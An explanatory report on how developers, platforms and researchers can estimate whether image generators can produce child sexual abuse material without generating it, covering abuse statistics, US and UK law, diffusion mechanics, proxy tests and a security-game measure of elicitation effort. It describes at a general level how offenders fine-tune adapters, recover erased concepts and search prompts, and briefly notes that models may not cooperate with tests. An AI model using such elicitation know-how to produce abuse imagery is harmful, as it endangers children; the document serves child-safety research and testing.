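# Measuring whether generative models can produce forbidden content without producing it

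## Why some model outputs cannot be tested directly

Text-to-image models are programs that turn a written description into a picture. Some people use them to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that here includes images made or altered with AI. A company that develops an image model, or a website that hosts models made by others, needs to know whether a model can produce CSAM before the public can use it. Testing this directly, by asking the model for such an image and looking at the result, is a crime in the United States and several other jurisdictions, so developers, platforms and researchers have started to look for indirect tests.

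A forbidden output is content that a tester may not lawfully or ethically produce, even for research. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An indirect test estimates the model's capability from a proxy, which is a permitted measurement used in place of the forbidden one. Capability means what someone can make the model produce with a stated amount of access and effort. The definition includes effort because a model that refuses a plain request may still produce the content if someone rewords the request, searches for inputs that work, or trains the model further. Researchers call these efforts elicitation.

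### How much AI-generated CSAM there is

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, is one of two organisations that supply most of the public figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It counts material that its analysts have assessed as illegal. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Videos increased faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

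The trend is less smooth than it appears from these numbers. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (IWF, 2026) reports 8,029 images and videos in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. Since there were almost no videos in 2024, the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025, if the IWF counted the same way in both years. The rise in 2026 therefore starts from a low base.

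The American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national reporting line, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 2025 figure is also given as 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that the larger figure includes more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon, which had detected suspected CSAM in data meant for training AI, and that these reports contained nothing investigators could use to find an offender or a victim.

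Of the more than 400,000 AI-linked reports that the U.S. CyberTipline logged in 2025, more than 200,000 lacked the detail to show what part AI had played. Another 145,000 concerned people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt included in the report. About 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge (EconoTimes, *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, 2026). A count based on inspecting the files may be more reliable. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files had flagged just over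 11,000.

Some models can produce forbidden content, and people are using them to do it. But a platform cannot tell from these totals which models produced the images, and by the time somebody reports an image, the harm has already happened.

### Why prompting and looking does not work here

Developers usually test a model by prompting it and inspecting its outputs, which is called generative evaluation. They often hire testers to act as attackers, a practice known as red teaming. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) gives legal, human and practical reasons why generative evaluation does not work for CSAM.

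*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, notes that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is unlawful in several jurisdictions, regardless of the tester's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. A tester whose request is refused may therefore already have committed an offence. The paper argues that AI safety research assumes researchers can get the data, prompt the model and publish a benchmark, and that CSAM rules these out. It lists 15 open problems, ten of which are subject to what it calls evaluation restrictions, meaning the ban on generating the material combined with the lack of any standard dataset to test against.

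According to Kale and colleagues, whose account is mainly of American practice, only law enforcement may generate CSAM to assess a model. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold the material and help others build detection tools, but they may not test whether a model can generate it. AI developers generally can neither hold the material nor run such tests. Police forces may lack the budget or the technical expertise. Kale and colleagues report that developers have settled for testing proxy concepts or have avoided such tests altogether.

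Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer has tested a model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Researchers read the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its evaluations. Two of the nine, for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, reported evaluations concerning CSAM. A third, for DALL-E 3, covered explicit content in general, and the other six reported no evaluation of explicit content, risks to children or CSAM. As the researchers stress, a company may have tested its model without reporting it in the card, but platforms and regulators then have no results to check.

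The second obstacle, which legal permission would not remove, is the harm to people who view CSAM as part of their job. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of trauma from content moderation, police work and data labelling. Hotlines limit the exposure with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a file that somebody has already reviewed. NCMEC analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match, so every successful test would produce new material for somebody to see. Automated red teaming and blurred previews help a little, but image models respond so unpredictably to odd prompts that testers still need human judgement.

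Direct testing is also difficult because a large hosting platform may carry a huge number of user-made variants alongside a few well-known base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite one platform on which users train hundreds of thousands of new variants in a single month. If a platform generated 100 test images from each of 200,000 new variants a month, reviewers would have to check 20 million images a month, compared with the 29.4 million that all reporting companies sent to NCMEC in 2025. A clean result would also be weak evidence that a model can't produce forbidden content, because the tester might have missed the prompts that elicit it.

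Kale and colleagues therefore list the automatic assessment of models as an open problem. They considered two existing lines of research. The first is extracting a model's training images, which would reveal whether they included CSAM, but current techniques do this by prompting the model for the images, which is also prohibited. The second is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They wrote that nobody had used it to audit a model for CSAM capability, and that a researcher who looked for abusive models to test it on would also face risks. In the same year, Suriyakumar and colleagues, three of whom also signed the position paper, offered a partial answer with Gaussian probing, which records a network's internal response to random noise.

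### How a text-to-image model works

To understand most of the indirect methods, readers need a rough idea of how a model turns a prompt into an image. The usual design is the diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many denoising steps. It has three main parts.

The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, so "a dog on a beach" and "a puppy by the sea" get similar numbers. Most of the image generation happens in the denoising network. To train it, developers take a captioned picture, mix random noise into it and have the network estimate which part is noise. A training program then adjusts the network slightly to improve its next estimate. After a great many rounds, the network can estimate the noise in pictures of almost anything.

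To generate an image, the program runs the network in a loop, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the encoded prompt to help estimate the noise, and the program subtracts some of it. The result is slightly less random and matches the prompt slightly better, and the program feeds it into the next step. Broad layout tends to emerge in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones.

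Many models carry out this loop on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers far smaller than the finished picture. The third part, the decoder, then expands the latent into pixels. A tester can run the network with the decoder switched off, so no picture appears on any screen or disk. Whether a fully denoised latent that nobody has decoded already counts as an image is more a legal question than an engineering one.

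Training sets a network's weights, or parameters, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Models in common use have from just under a billion weights to 12 billion or more. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they change with every prompt and every denoising step. Anyone who has the model on their own machine can record them at any point. Suriyakumar and colleagues note from earlier research that diffusion models seem to represent high-level concepts in their activations in a way that stays coherent from step to step. If so, someone recording the activations can tell part of what a model is about to draw before it draws it.

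Few people train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of pictures. The cheapest common method produces a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small file of weight changes that specializes a larger model. Much of a network consists of rectangular tables of weights, and a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and learns a correction to it, which it stores as two smaller tables, one 1,000 by 10 and the other 10 by 1,000. Multiplying them gives a full-sized correction, but together they hold only 20,000 numbers, 2% of the original. The correction can shift the table in only ten independent directions, but that is plenty for teaching a model a drawing style or a particular face.

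An adapter has no effect until someone loads it onto its base model, and users can load several at once. Most adapters are harmless. They are easy to trade because the files are small, and Suriyakumar and colleagues report that offenders fine-tune models to depict particular children, including previous victims. Hosting platforms therefore need to screen the adapters themselves, preferably after upload and before release.

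How much a tester can see depends on who holds the model's parameters, or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, where it can check the prompts users send and the images they get back, and can suspend accounts. An outside tester sees only what a user sees, unless the company grants more access. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, so its users can delete a safety filter or train away a refusal unmonitored. Kale and colleagues state that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models optimised to make it, derive from open models. But open weights also help auditors, who can read activations and run experiments that no closed service would allow.

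### Filtering, erasure and why neither settles the question

Developers can remove an ability from a model in two main ways, one of which is concept filtering, where they remove examples of a concept from the data before training. Even a detector that is 99.9% accurate misses some examples in a collection of scraped web images, and nobody knows how many can remain before the model learns the concept.

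In concept erasure, the developer changes a trained model so that it stops producing a concept, often using only a verbal description of that concept. This costs far less than retraining from scratch. However, carefully chosen prompts or further training can bring an erased concept back. An attempt to do this is called a recovery attack.

A perfect filter for CSAM would not be enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately, which is called composition. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pornography with adults might combine the two without having seen any abusive images. Kale and colleagues tested composition with harmless images. They trained small diffusion models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and people with other hair colours wearing glasses, so that no training picture showed both traits. With 750 pictures of people wearing glasses,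 about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blonde person in glasses. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. In a companion test with black hair, they steered generation toward the combination and got it 9% of the time with 64 pictures of people wearing glasses and 27% of the time with 250.

The thresholds probably do not transfer, because the models had 295 million parameters and drew faces 128 pixels wide, and adding glasses to a face is presumably one of the easier combinations. The gap between the two tests' results is more informative, although the change of hair colour makes the comparison less clean. A model may produce a combination quite often for someone trying to elicit it, yet almost never otherwise. Researchers using an indirect test have to state which of these two rates it estimates.

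### Five kinds of proxy

Researchers have tried five kinds of substitute for the forbidden test. One is a stand-in concept (second row below), a harmless concept that they test instead of the forbidden one because the two share some structure, as with glasses and hair colour above.

| Proxy | What the tester observes | Access | What the test produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component concepts | Whether the model can depict each ingredient of the forbidden output separately | Prompting | Lawful images, one ingredient at a time |
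| Stand-in concept | Whether the model can combine ingredients in a harmless case of similar structure | Prompting; for studies of filtering, the means to train models | Harmless images |
| Internal activations | How the network responds inside to noise or text | The weights | Numbers, no image |
| Scoring without sampling | How likely the model is to produce a given output | The weights or the model's reported probabilities, plus an output to score | A score, no image |
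| Recovery attacks | Whether an erased concept comes back, and with how much effort | Anything from prompting to the weights and further training | Images of a harmless concept that the tester had erased |

Tests of components, stand-ins and erased concepts all produce a picture that a person or a classifier can examine, but the tester must then argue that the model would treat the forbidden concept in the same way. Reading activations and scoring outputs are forms of non-generative evaluation, in which the tester judges the model from its weights or internal activations without generating any output. These methods can test the model on the forbidden concept itself, but it is doubtful how well the resulting numbers predict what the model would draw.

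A method that generates no images can still be unlawful. Suriyakumar and colleagues discuss an earlier technique for auditing adapters without generating anything, which needs a small set of reference images of the target concept. Such images are easy to obtain for most concepts, but an auditor testing for CSAM would have to possess CSAM.

### Other forbidden outputs

The same difficulty arises, in milder forms, wherever the test output is itself harmful. Generating a sexual image of a real person without consent wrongs that person even if only a tester sees it, although an adult, unlike a child, could agree to a test on their own photographs. This problem overlaps with that of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Children in the UK filed 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according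 to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), which cautions that AI did not necessarily make all of the images. Hazardous biological information is dangerous when it is correct, and few people have the expertise to judge whether it is, but a vetted specialist can read it in private. Malware is easier still to test, since developers may lawfully write examples and train safeguards on them. Kale and colleagues also compare CSAM with state secrets, which a person with the right clearance may read, and with medical records, where privacy law restricts the use of real records but does not forbid generating artificial ones. They write that CSAM is the only kind of media that is illegal in the United States to create, possess or distribute, and that no level of security clearance permits access to it.

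## What the law lets a tester do

The usual way to test an image model is to obtain it, perhaps gather examples of the forbidden content, look for inputs that elicit it, and then generate images. With CSAM, any of these steps can be a crime, and each prohibition rules out a different technique.

### Where a test becomes an offence

Many techniques for examining a model require examples. A tester might train a classifier to recognise the target concept, or measure how closely a model's outputs resemble known images. The earlier technique for auditing adapters also needs a small reference set. For CSAM, almost nobody may legally possess the examples, and working through the few organisations that are allowed to is slow. When one of Thorn's models underperforms, the organisation's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review the material, according to *How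 Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

The most obvious offence is generating a forbidden image, and it remains an offence if the tester blurs the output, has a classifier inspect it instead of a person, or deletes it within a second. These measures spare people from seeing the image, but the tester has still made it. Kale and colleagues point out that an attempt may be unlawful even if it fails.

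A tester who switches off the decoder and keeps only the finished latent still takes a legal risk, because legislators have already written definitions broad enough to cover this kind of data. In the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the rules on deleting intimate images also cover "data stored by any means which is capable of conversion into a photograph". Those rules do not deal with testing for CSAM, but a court applying similar wording to a finished latent could easily call it an image. A method that never runs the denoising loop toward the forbidden content is safer.

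The legal risk in searching for inputs is easier to miss. People who test for other dangers use programs that repeatedly adjust an input, keeping the changes that bring the output closer to a target. A failed search is much better evidence that a model can't produce the content than a single refusal is. But a tester who sets CSAM as the target is working toward an illegal image in every round, and a prosecutor could call that an attempt even if the search fails. This is one reason to study recovery attacks on harmless concepts.

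A tester may also want a model already known to produce CSAM, because without one it is hard to tell whether a detection method works. The new British Act makes it an offence to possess such a model. Further training is among the most thorough ways to find out how much effort it takes to bring out an ability, but a tester who trains a model to produce CSAM has made a model that the offence covers.

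Nobody has defined exactly which tests remain lawful. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back "because there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Some legal tests probably never happen for this reason.

### The United States

Mithani found that American federal law has no safe harbour for companies or researchers who want to check whether a model can create CSAM. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from prosecution if they stay within set conditions.

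In 2024 Meta, Microsoft and several other companies committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. They have therefore promised a test that they may not legally be able to carry out in full. An Anthropic spokesperson said that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not detail its approach.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. Tens of millions of people use the large companies' models every day, she argues, so the public benefits if those companies can make them as safe as possible. Their red teams now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. She thinks Congress could make it harder for offenders to exploit the exception by posing as researchers if it gave immunity only to a particular company's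 employees and contractors. That restriction would presumably also exclude academics who examine open-weight models on their own initiative, although most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models.

Pfefferkorn also describes ways to act without Congress. The Department of Justice could publish a comfort letter, a statement that it will not prosecute red teaming of this kind. The department set a precedent in 2022 with a policy that excluded good-faith security research from charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. An executive order might have the same effect. But a later administration can withdraw either one, and a company that had kept its test outputs under the old policy could then be at risk of prosecution. The department could also reach private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn points out that this would not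 work on a large scale.

Some states have already acted. Arkansas wrote an exception for adversarial testing into its law on possessing CSAM. The exception protects testers only from charges under Arkansas law. A state legislature cannot create exceptions to federal law, so a tester could still face federal charges over the same image. A comfort letter from the Department of Justice would not bind state prosecutors. An act of Congress could protect testers from both federal and state charges if it also overrode state law.

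Pfefferkorn recommends a short bill modelled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to preserve their reports to NCMEC for a year and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. A safe harbour may be harder to pass. She has heard the objection on Capitol Hill that safer red teaming would only help Big Tech, when Big Tech ought to be punished.

### What the Anderegg ruling changes

In August 2026 a panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene images of minors (*United States v. Anderegg*, Judge Lee, 2026). The decision might seem to loosen these rules. Prosecutors had also charged him with producing and distributing such images, and with sending such material to a child under sixteen. The government says he made the images on his own laptop with a text-to-image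 model, and concedes that they depict no actual child.

The outcome depended on three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets governments ban CSAM even at home, but it concerned material depicting actual children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court rejected the government's case for banning virtual material. The trial judge in *Anderegg* thought the government was making substantially the same arguments again. Since Anderegg's images showed no actual child, the panel held that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case.

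Testers gain almost nothing from this ruling. A person may have a right to keep an image at home even if making it was a crime, but a tester has to produce an image before possessing it. Anderegg still faces the production and distribution charges, which the trial judge refused to dismiss and which were not part of the appeal. The protection also depends on the privacy of the home, which doesn't cover a company's office or rented server. It requires that no actual child be involved, and a tester can't guarantee that if a model may have learned from photographs of real victims. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling "narrow by design". Anderegg challenged the statute only as it applied to him, so the court considered only the facts of his case.

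The Supreme Court may change this. Lee wrote that the panel had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but was not free to redraw them. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI. Narrowing the right to possess such images would leave testers no worse off than they are now, and broadening it would help them only if it extended to production.

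### The British testing defence

The UK has chosen to license testers instead. Before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, companies were "legally blocked" from testing models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or ran a significant legal risk if they tried, according to the Home Office in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025). Developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force two months later, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

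The Act creates an offence covering anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" sexual abuse images of children. This can be a program, an electronic file or an online service, so a LoRA adapter can qualify as well as a complete model. Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers one can go to prison for up to five years. A general-purpose model that somebody misuses apparently falls outside the definition. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse.

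Liability under the Act also depends on what a person knows. Someone who possesses such a model has a defence if they neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it. A hosting platform commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Indirect tests could therefore have a legal importance that their inventors may not have planned. Suppose a platform screens its adapters by reading their activations, and one scores very high. If the platform left the file up, it would find it harder to plead ignorance, even though nobody had seen an abusive image. The Act does not settle whether such a score amounts to knowledge.

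The generator offence has defences for the intelligence services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester might try to rely on the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove that purpose in court.

The separate testing defence is meant to remove that gamble. The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to a list of offences, but does not itself exempt any tester. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. The minister can then authorise organisations one at a time, without going back to Parliament. The regulations may let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. They may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. An authorised tester could investigate whether somebody built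 a model for abuse and test whether an ordinary model can produce prohibited material. The original bill provided only for investigating abuse-image generators, and the government widened it in November 2025.

The offences on the list include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing an abuse-image generator. The list omits at least two of the Act's other new offences that a test could involve: making a generator of fake intimate images, and possessing pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16. Ministers can add offences by regulation. The Home Office had asked for this power partly in case a future law created an offence without adding it to the list.

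The power to make the regulations came into force on 29 June 2026. By early December the government did not appear to have made them or authorised anyone. The news service MLex gave the IWF only as an example of an organisation that ministers might approve. According to the official text of the Act in late August, the generator offence was not yet in force either. For now, a British company that prompts its own model for CSAM runs much the same risk as before.

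### Arguments over exceptions

The argument for an exception is that developers cannot fix weaknesses they are not allowed to look for. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the testing defence, told the House of Lords that it could help a company "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Greenberg reported in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that Kerry Smith, chief executive of the IWF, said the announcement could be a "vital step" toward making AI products safe before release.

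The most common worry is that offenders would pose as safety staff to get protection for making CSAM. Pfefferkorn proposes requiring a tie to a company. Under the British approach, the government approves each tester beforehand, which is slower but harder to cheat, and can cover charities as well as developers. Neither removes the risk entirely. The UK Government memorandum cites the danger that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions as a reason for keeping the power to create a criminal penalty.

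Vetting does not prevent testing from creating new illegal images, which somebody has to secure and then destroy, or from harming the staff who view them. The problem is worst with models tuned to depict a particular child. According to the UK Government factsheet, the IWF found a single web page linking to models featuring 128 different named victims. Generating images to test one of those models would create a new abuse image of someone offenders have already abused, and a minister's authorisation does not replace that person's consent. For these models, an indirect test is better even where the law permits a direct one.

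Some campaigners think the British defence is too weak because it permits developers to test but does not oblige them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* noted that some of them wanted the government to go further, and one response to the announcement, quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, called for "a mandatory duty for AI developers" to use the new provision. They have a point, since a company that expects a bad result has little reason to volunteer, and few developers report such tests now. But a duty to run direct tests would multiply the illegal images and the number of people exposed to them, and it would be hard to enforce against anonymous users who upload adapters. A duty to test by some adequate method, direct or indirect, would avoid much of that harm.

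Such a duty would achieve little unless the indirect methods work. In the United States, and in Britain until ministers authorise testers, indirect evidence is the only kind that developers, platforms and researchers can gather without risking prosecution. If the British scheme starts, authorised testers could directly test a small sample of models and check the indirect methods against the results.

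## Defining a model's ability to produce an output

People can't judge an indirect test until they agree on what it estimates. The question "Can this model produce CSAM?" is too vague, because the answer depends on how much access the user has and how much effort they make.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a tester has to specify the cases to try, the conditions of the test and the standard of success. They imagine a man who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester must choose the vases, decide how long he may look at each and in what light, and know the right answers. For an AI model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any filters around the model.

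The standard of success must include some degree of reliability, or every model would count as able to do everything. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks each word at random. It has some chance of writing any text, yet few claims about its abilities are true. Likewise, a program that coloured pixels at random could in principle draw any illegal image, but it would almost certainly not do so within a human lifetime.

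A failed test doesn't show that the ability is missing. Kevin may fail because the room is dark. If a perfect filter blocks every forbidden image, the product can't deliver one, but on Harding and Sharadin's account the model inside it still has the ability.

How reliable a model has to be depends on what people want from it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on text models, sorts tasks by the model's probability of success, with one threshold below which a task is practically impossible and another above which it is reliably solvable. A calculator that is right one time in twenty is useless, but an image model that produces a forbidden image at the same rate is dangerous because an offender can discard the other nineteen outputs.

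### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game. They state what an attacker may do and what counts as winning, then ask how likely the attacker is to win. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) applies this idea to text-to-image models. The adversary is a user who wants CSAM from a model M and chooses a way of adapting the model (T), a distribution of prompts (P) and a distribution of starting noise (Z). The game has four steps.

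1. The adversary adapts the model, which gives M′ = T(M).
2. The adversary draws a prompt p and starting noise z from the chosen distributions.
3. The adapted model produces an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labeling function L examines the image. The adversary wins if its labels match the ones the adversary wanted.

T can also be "change nothing", so the same game covers someone who only types prompts into a website. Such a user usually cannot choose T and has to accept ordinary random noise for Z. Someone with the weights can choose all three freely. Customers of companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service are between these cases, because they can choose among the adaptations on offer.

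In the simplest version, L gives one of two labels, "CSAM" or "not CSAM". It can also record the person's apparent age and whether the picture looks like a photograph or resembles a particular child. The game can therefore describe a model that someone has tuned to depict one victim, which a yes-or-no question about CSAM would miss.

The definition is useful even if nobody plays the game with CSAM. Creţu and colleagues played it with a harmless stand-in concept, a child wearing glasses.

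### Counting the attempts

Let r be the probability that the adversary wins with one query, meaning one pass through steps 2 to 4. The probability of losing once is 1 − r, and the probability of losing n independent queries in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of winning at least once in n queries is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Creţu and colleagues define Q as the smallest n that brings this probability to at least 95%. If r is 0.5, four queries all fail 6.25% of the time and five all fail 3.1% of the time, so Q is 5. If r is 0.23, 11 queries all fail 5.6% of the time and 12 all fail 4.3% of the time, so Q is 12. If r is 0.01, Q is 299. For small values of r, Q is roughly 3 divided by r.

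The last column of this table assumes that producing and checking an image takes ten seconds.

| Chance of success per query (r) | Queries needed (Q) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 0.23 | 12 | 2 minutes |
| 0.01 | 299 | about 50 minutes |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 11 months |

If a model produces a forbidden image once in 100 attempts, someone who keeps generating for an hour will probably get it, even though the model may look safe to a tester who tries a few dozen times.

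Q describes the effort of getting a first image with a fixed strategy, so it overstates the effort for someone who learns along the way. Suppose one prompt in ten always works and the others never do. Then r is 0.1 and Q is 29, but once the adversary has found a working prompt, every further image takes a single query. Creţu and colleagues also tested a program that searches for good prompts, but the Q they report for it leaves out the images generated during the search. A fuller account would include the effort of that search.

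### The time needed to adapt the model

Adapting the model takes time too. Creţu and colleagues write t₁ for the time needed to adapt it and t₂ for the time needed to generate and label one image. They call a model secure against a particular adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max,

where t_max is a period that the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years. At ten seconds an image, one machine could make about 63 million queries in 20 years. A developer relying on Q alone would have to push r below about one in 21 million. An adversary with a hundred machines would need only a hundredth of the time.

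For a closed model that nobody outside the company can adapt, t₁ is zero and the defence depends on making Q very large. The company can also suspend accounts, although Creţu and colleagues note that an adversary can open several.

With open weights, t₁ matters most, because the adversary adapts the model once and the adaptation helps with every later query. If a model's r really is one in 21 million, an adaptation that takes 16 minutes and raises r to 0.5 cuts the total time from 20 years to less than 17 minutes. In the experiments with the harmless concept, the two kinds of adaptation took 16 and 36 minutes on a single graphics card. An adversary may not need even that long, because someone else can do the work and share the adapter.

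Creţu and colleagues conclude that a defence for open weights should make successful adaptation about as costly as training a model from scratch. Raising the cost further would add little protection, because an adversary would train a new model instead.

Harding and Sharadin hold that further training creates a new model, so success afterwards doesn't directly show what the original could do. But if the training took very little computation, they accept its success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability, and they suggest using the amount of computation to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. A platform deciding whether to host a model needs to know how much work it would take to get a forbidden image from the file, but doesn't need to settle whether further training creates a new model.

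### Why tests can show danger but not safety

A tester can prove that a model is able to produce a forbidden image by generating one, but can't prove that it is unable to by generating only harmless images. To show that a model is secure against everyone, a tester would have to cover every adaptation, prompt and pattern of starting noise. Creţu and colleagues say that experiments can't feasibly do this, and that the theory of these models is too immature for a mathematical proof.

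The formula for Q also shows that finding no forbidden images is weak evidence that a model can't produce them. If a tester draws 299 images with one strategy and none is forbidden, the tester can be 95% confident that this strategy succeeds less than 1% of the time. Reducing that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million images, none of them forbidden. Even then, the result applies only to that strategy and that version of the model, and a different strategy may have a much higher r.

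Researchers who test text models have the same difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't generally rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when requests were in an unusual encoding, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests set a lower bound on a model's capability, but set an upper bound only if the model cooperates. This matters even if an image generator isn't scheming, because a person who uploads an abusive adapter has good reason to make it look harmless.

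A test report should therefore state how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation methods applies only to one test set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) says providers should publish their results as lower bounds, with the test conditions, and finish this work before releasing open weights, because they lose control afterwards. The testers' effort should also resemble a real attacker's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on this point. It gave one policy 50% because it listed elicitation methods but did not connect them to what likely attackers would do.

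Q has the same asymmetry. A Q of 12 is enough to show that a defence has failed, but Creţu and colleagues doubt that even a Q of 100,000 would show that a defence works. Offenders already take serious legal risks, can share the cost of computing, and may consider waiting several days safer than looking for material made without AI.

Gaps in testing are not evidence that a particular model has a hidden ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that such gaps create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous capability exists. A platform that removed every model it couldn't prove safe would have to remove all of them.

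### Deciding whether the adversary has won

Everything so far assumes that L gives the right answer. For CSAM it often can't, because people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit conduct and about whether a generated figure looks under 18. Creţu and colleagues found disagreement even with their harmless concept, a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated each image on a seven-point scale, from −3 (very confident that it did not show the concept) to 3 (very confident that it did). The researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a success and averaged the results to get r.

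A stricter cut-off would have lowered r and raised Q without any change to the model. Halving r from 0.23 to 0.115 would raise Q from 12 to 25. Values of Q from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies count successes in the same way.

It is also unclear whose standard L should follow. Creţu and colleagues suggest that defences should aim to stop models from producing images that offenders would find useful, since preventing CSAM in an absolute sense may not be decidable. They admit that this requires better knowledge of what offenders look for. A crude image that no offender would want may still be illegal and may still harm the child it depicts, so a developer could meet this standard and still break the law.

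### What somebody trained an adapter on

A hosting platform that screens thousands of adapters can't work through all these choices for each one. Suriyakumar and colleagues accept that capability "is not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation" but depends on how people will use the adapter and what the platform will tolerate. That tolerance can vary by subject. A platform might allow some adult content but no sexual content involving minors.

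Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question, whether somebody fine-tuned this adapter directly on material from the forbidden category. The answer is yes or no, and the prompts people use later don't change it. Researchers don't have to imagine an adversary or label any outputs to answer it. With enough adapters whose training history is known, they can train a classifier to distinguish those fine-tuned on such material from those that weren't. Suriyakumar and colleagues do this using the network's activations. The new British offence covering abuse-image generators depends on a similar question.

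An adapter's training history may not match what it can produce. Someone may train an adapter on CSAM so badly that it produces only smears, and its r may be close to zero. An adapter that was not trained on CSAM may still help to produce it when a user combines it with another adapter or merges it into a different model. Suriyakumar and colleagues state that their target leaves out these routes. It also leaves out base models, which may have the ability through composition even though nobody specialized them for abuse. A clean result from such a screen means only that the platform found no sign of direct training on the category.

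### How often ordinary use produces the output

Capability also differs from propensity, which is how often a model produces something in normal use. In the security game, a tester can measure propensity by leaving the model unchanged and using prompts that ordinary customers type, or measure capability by choosing the adaptation and prompts that work best within stated limits on time and access.

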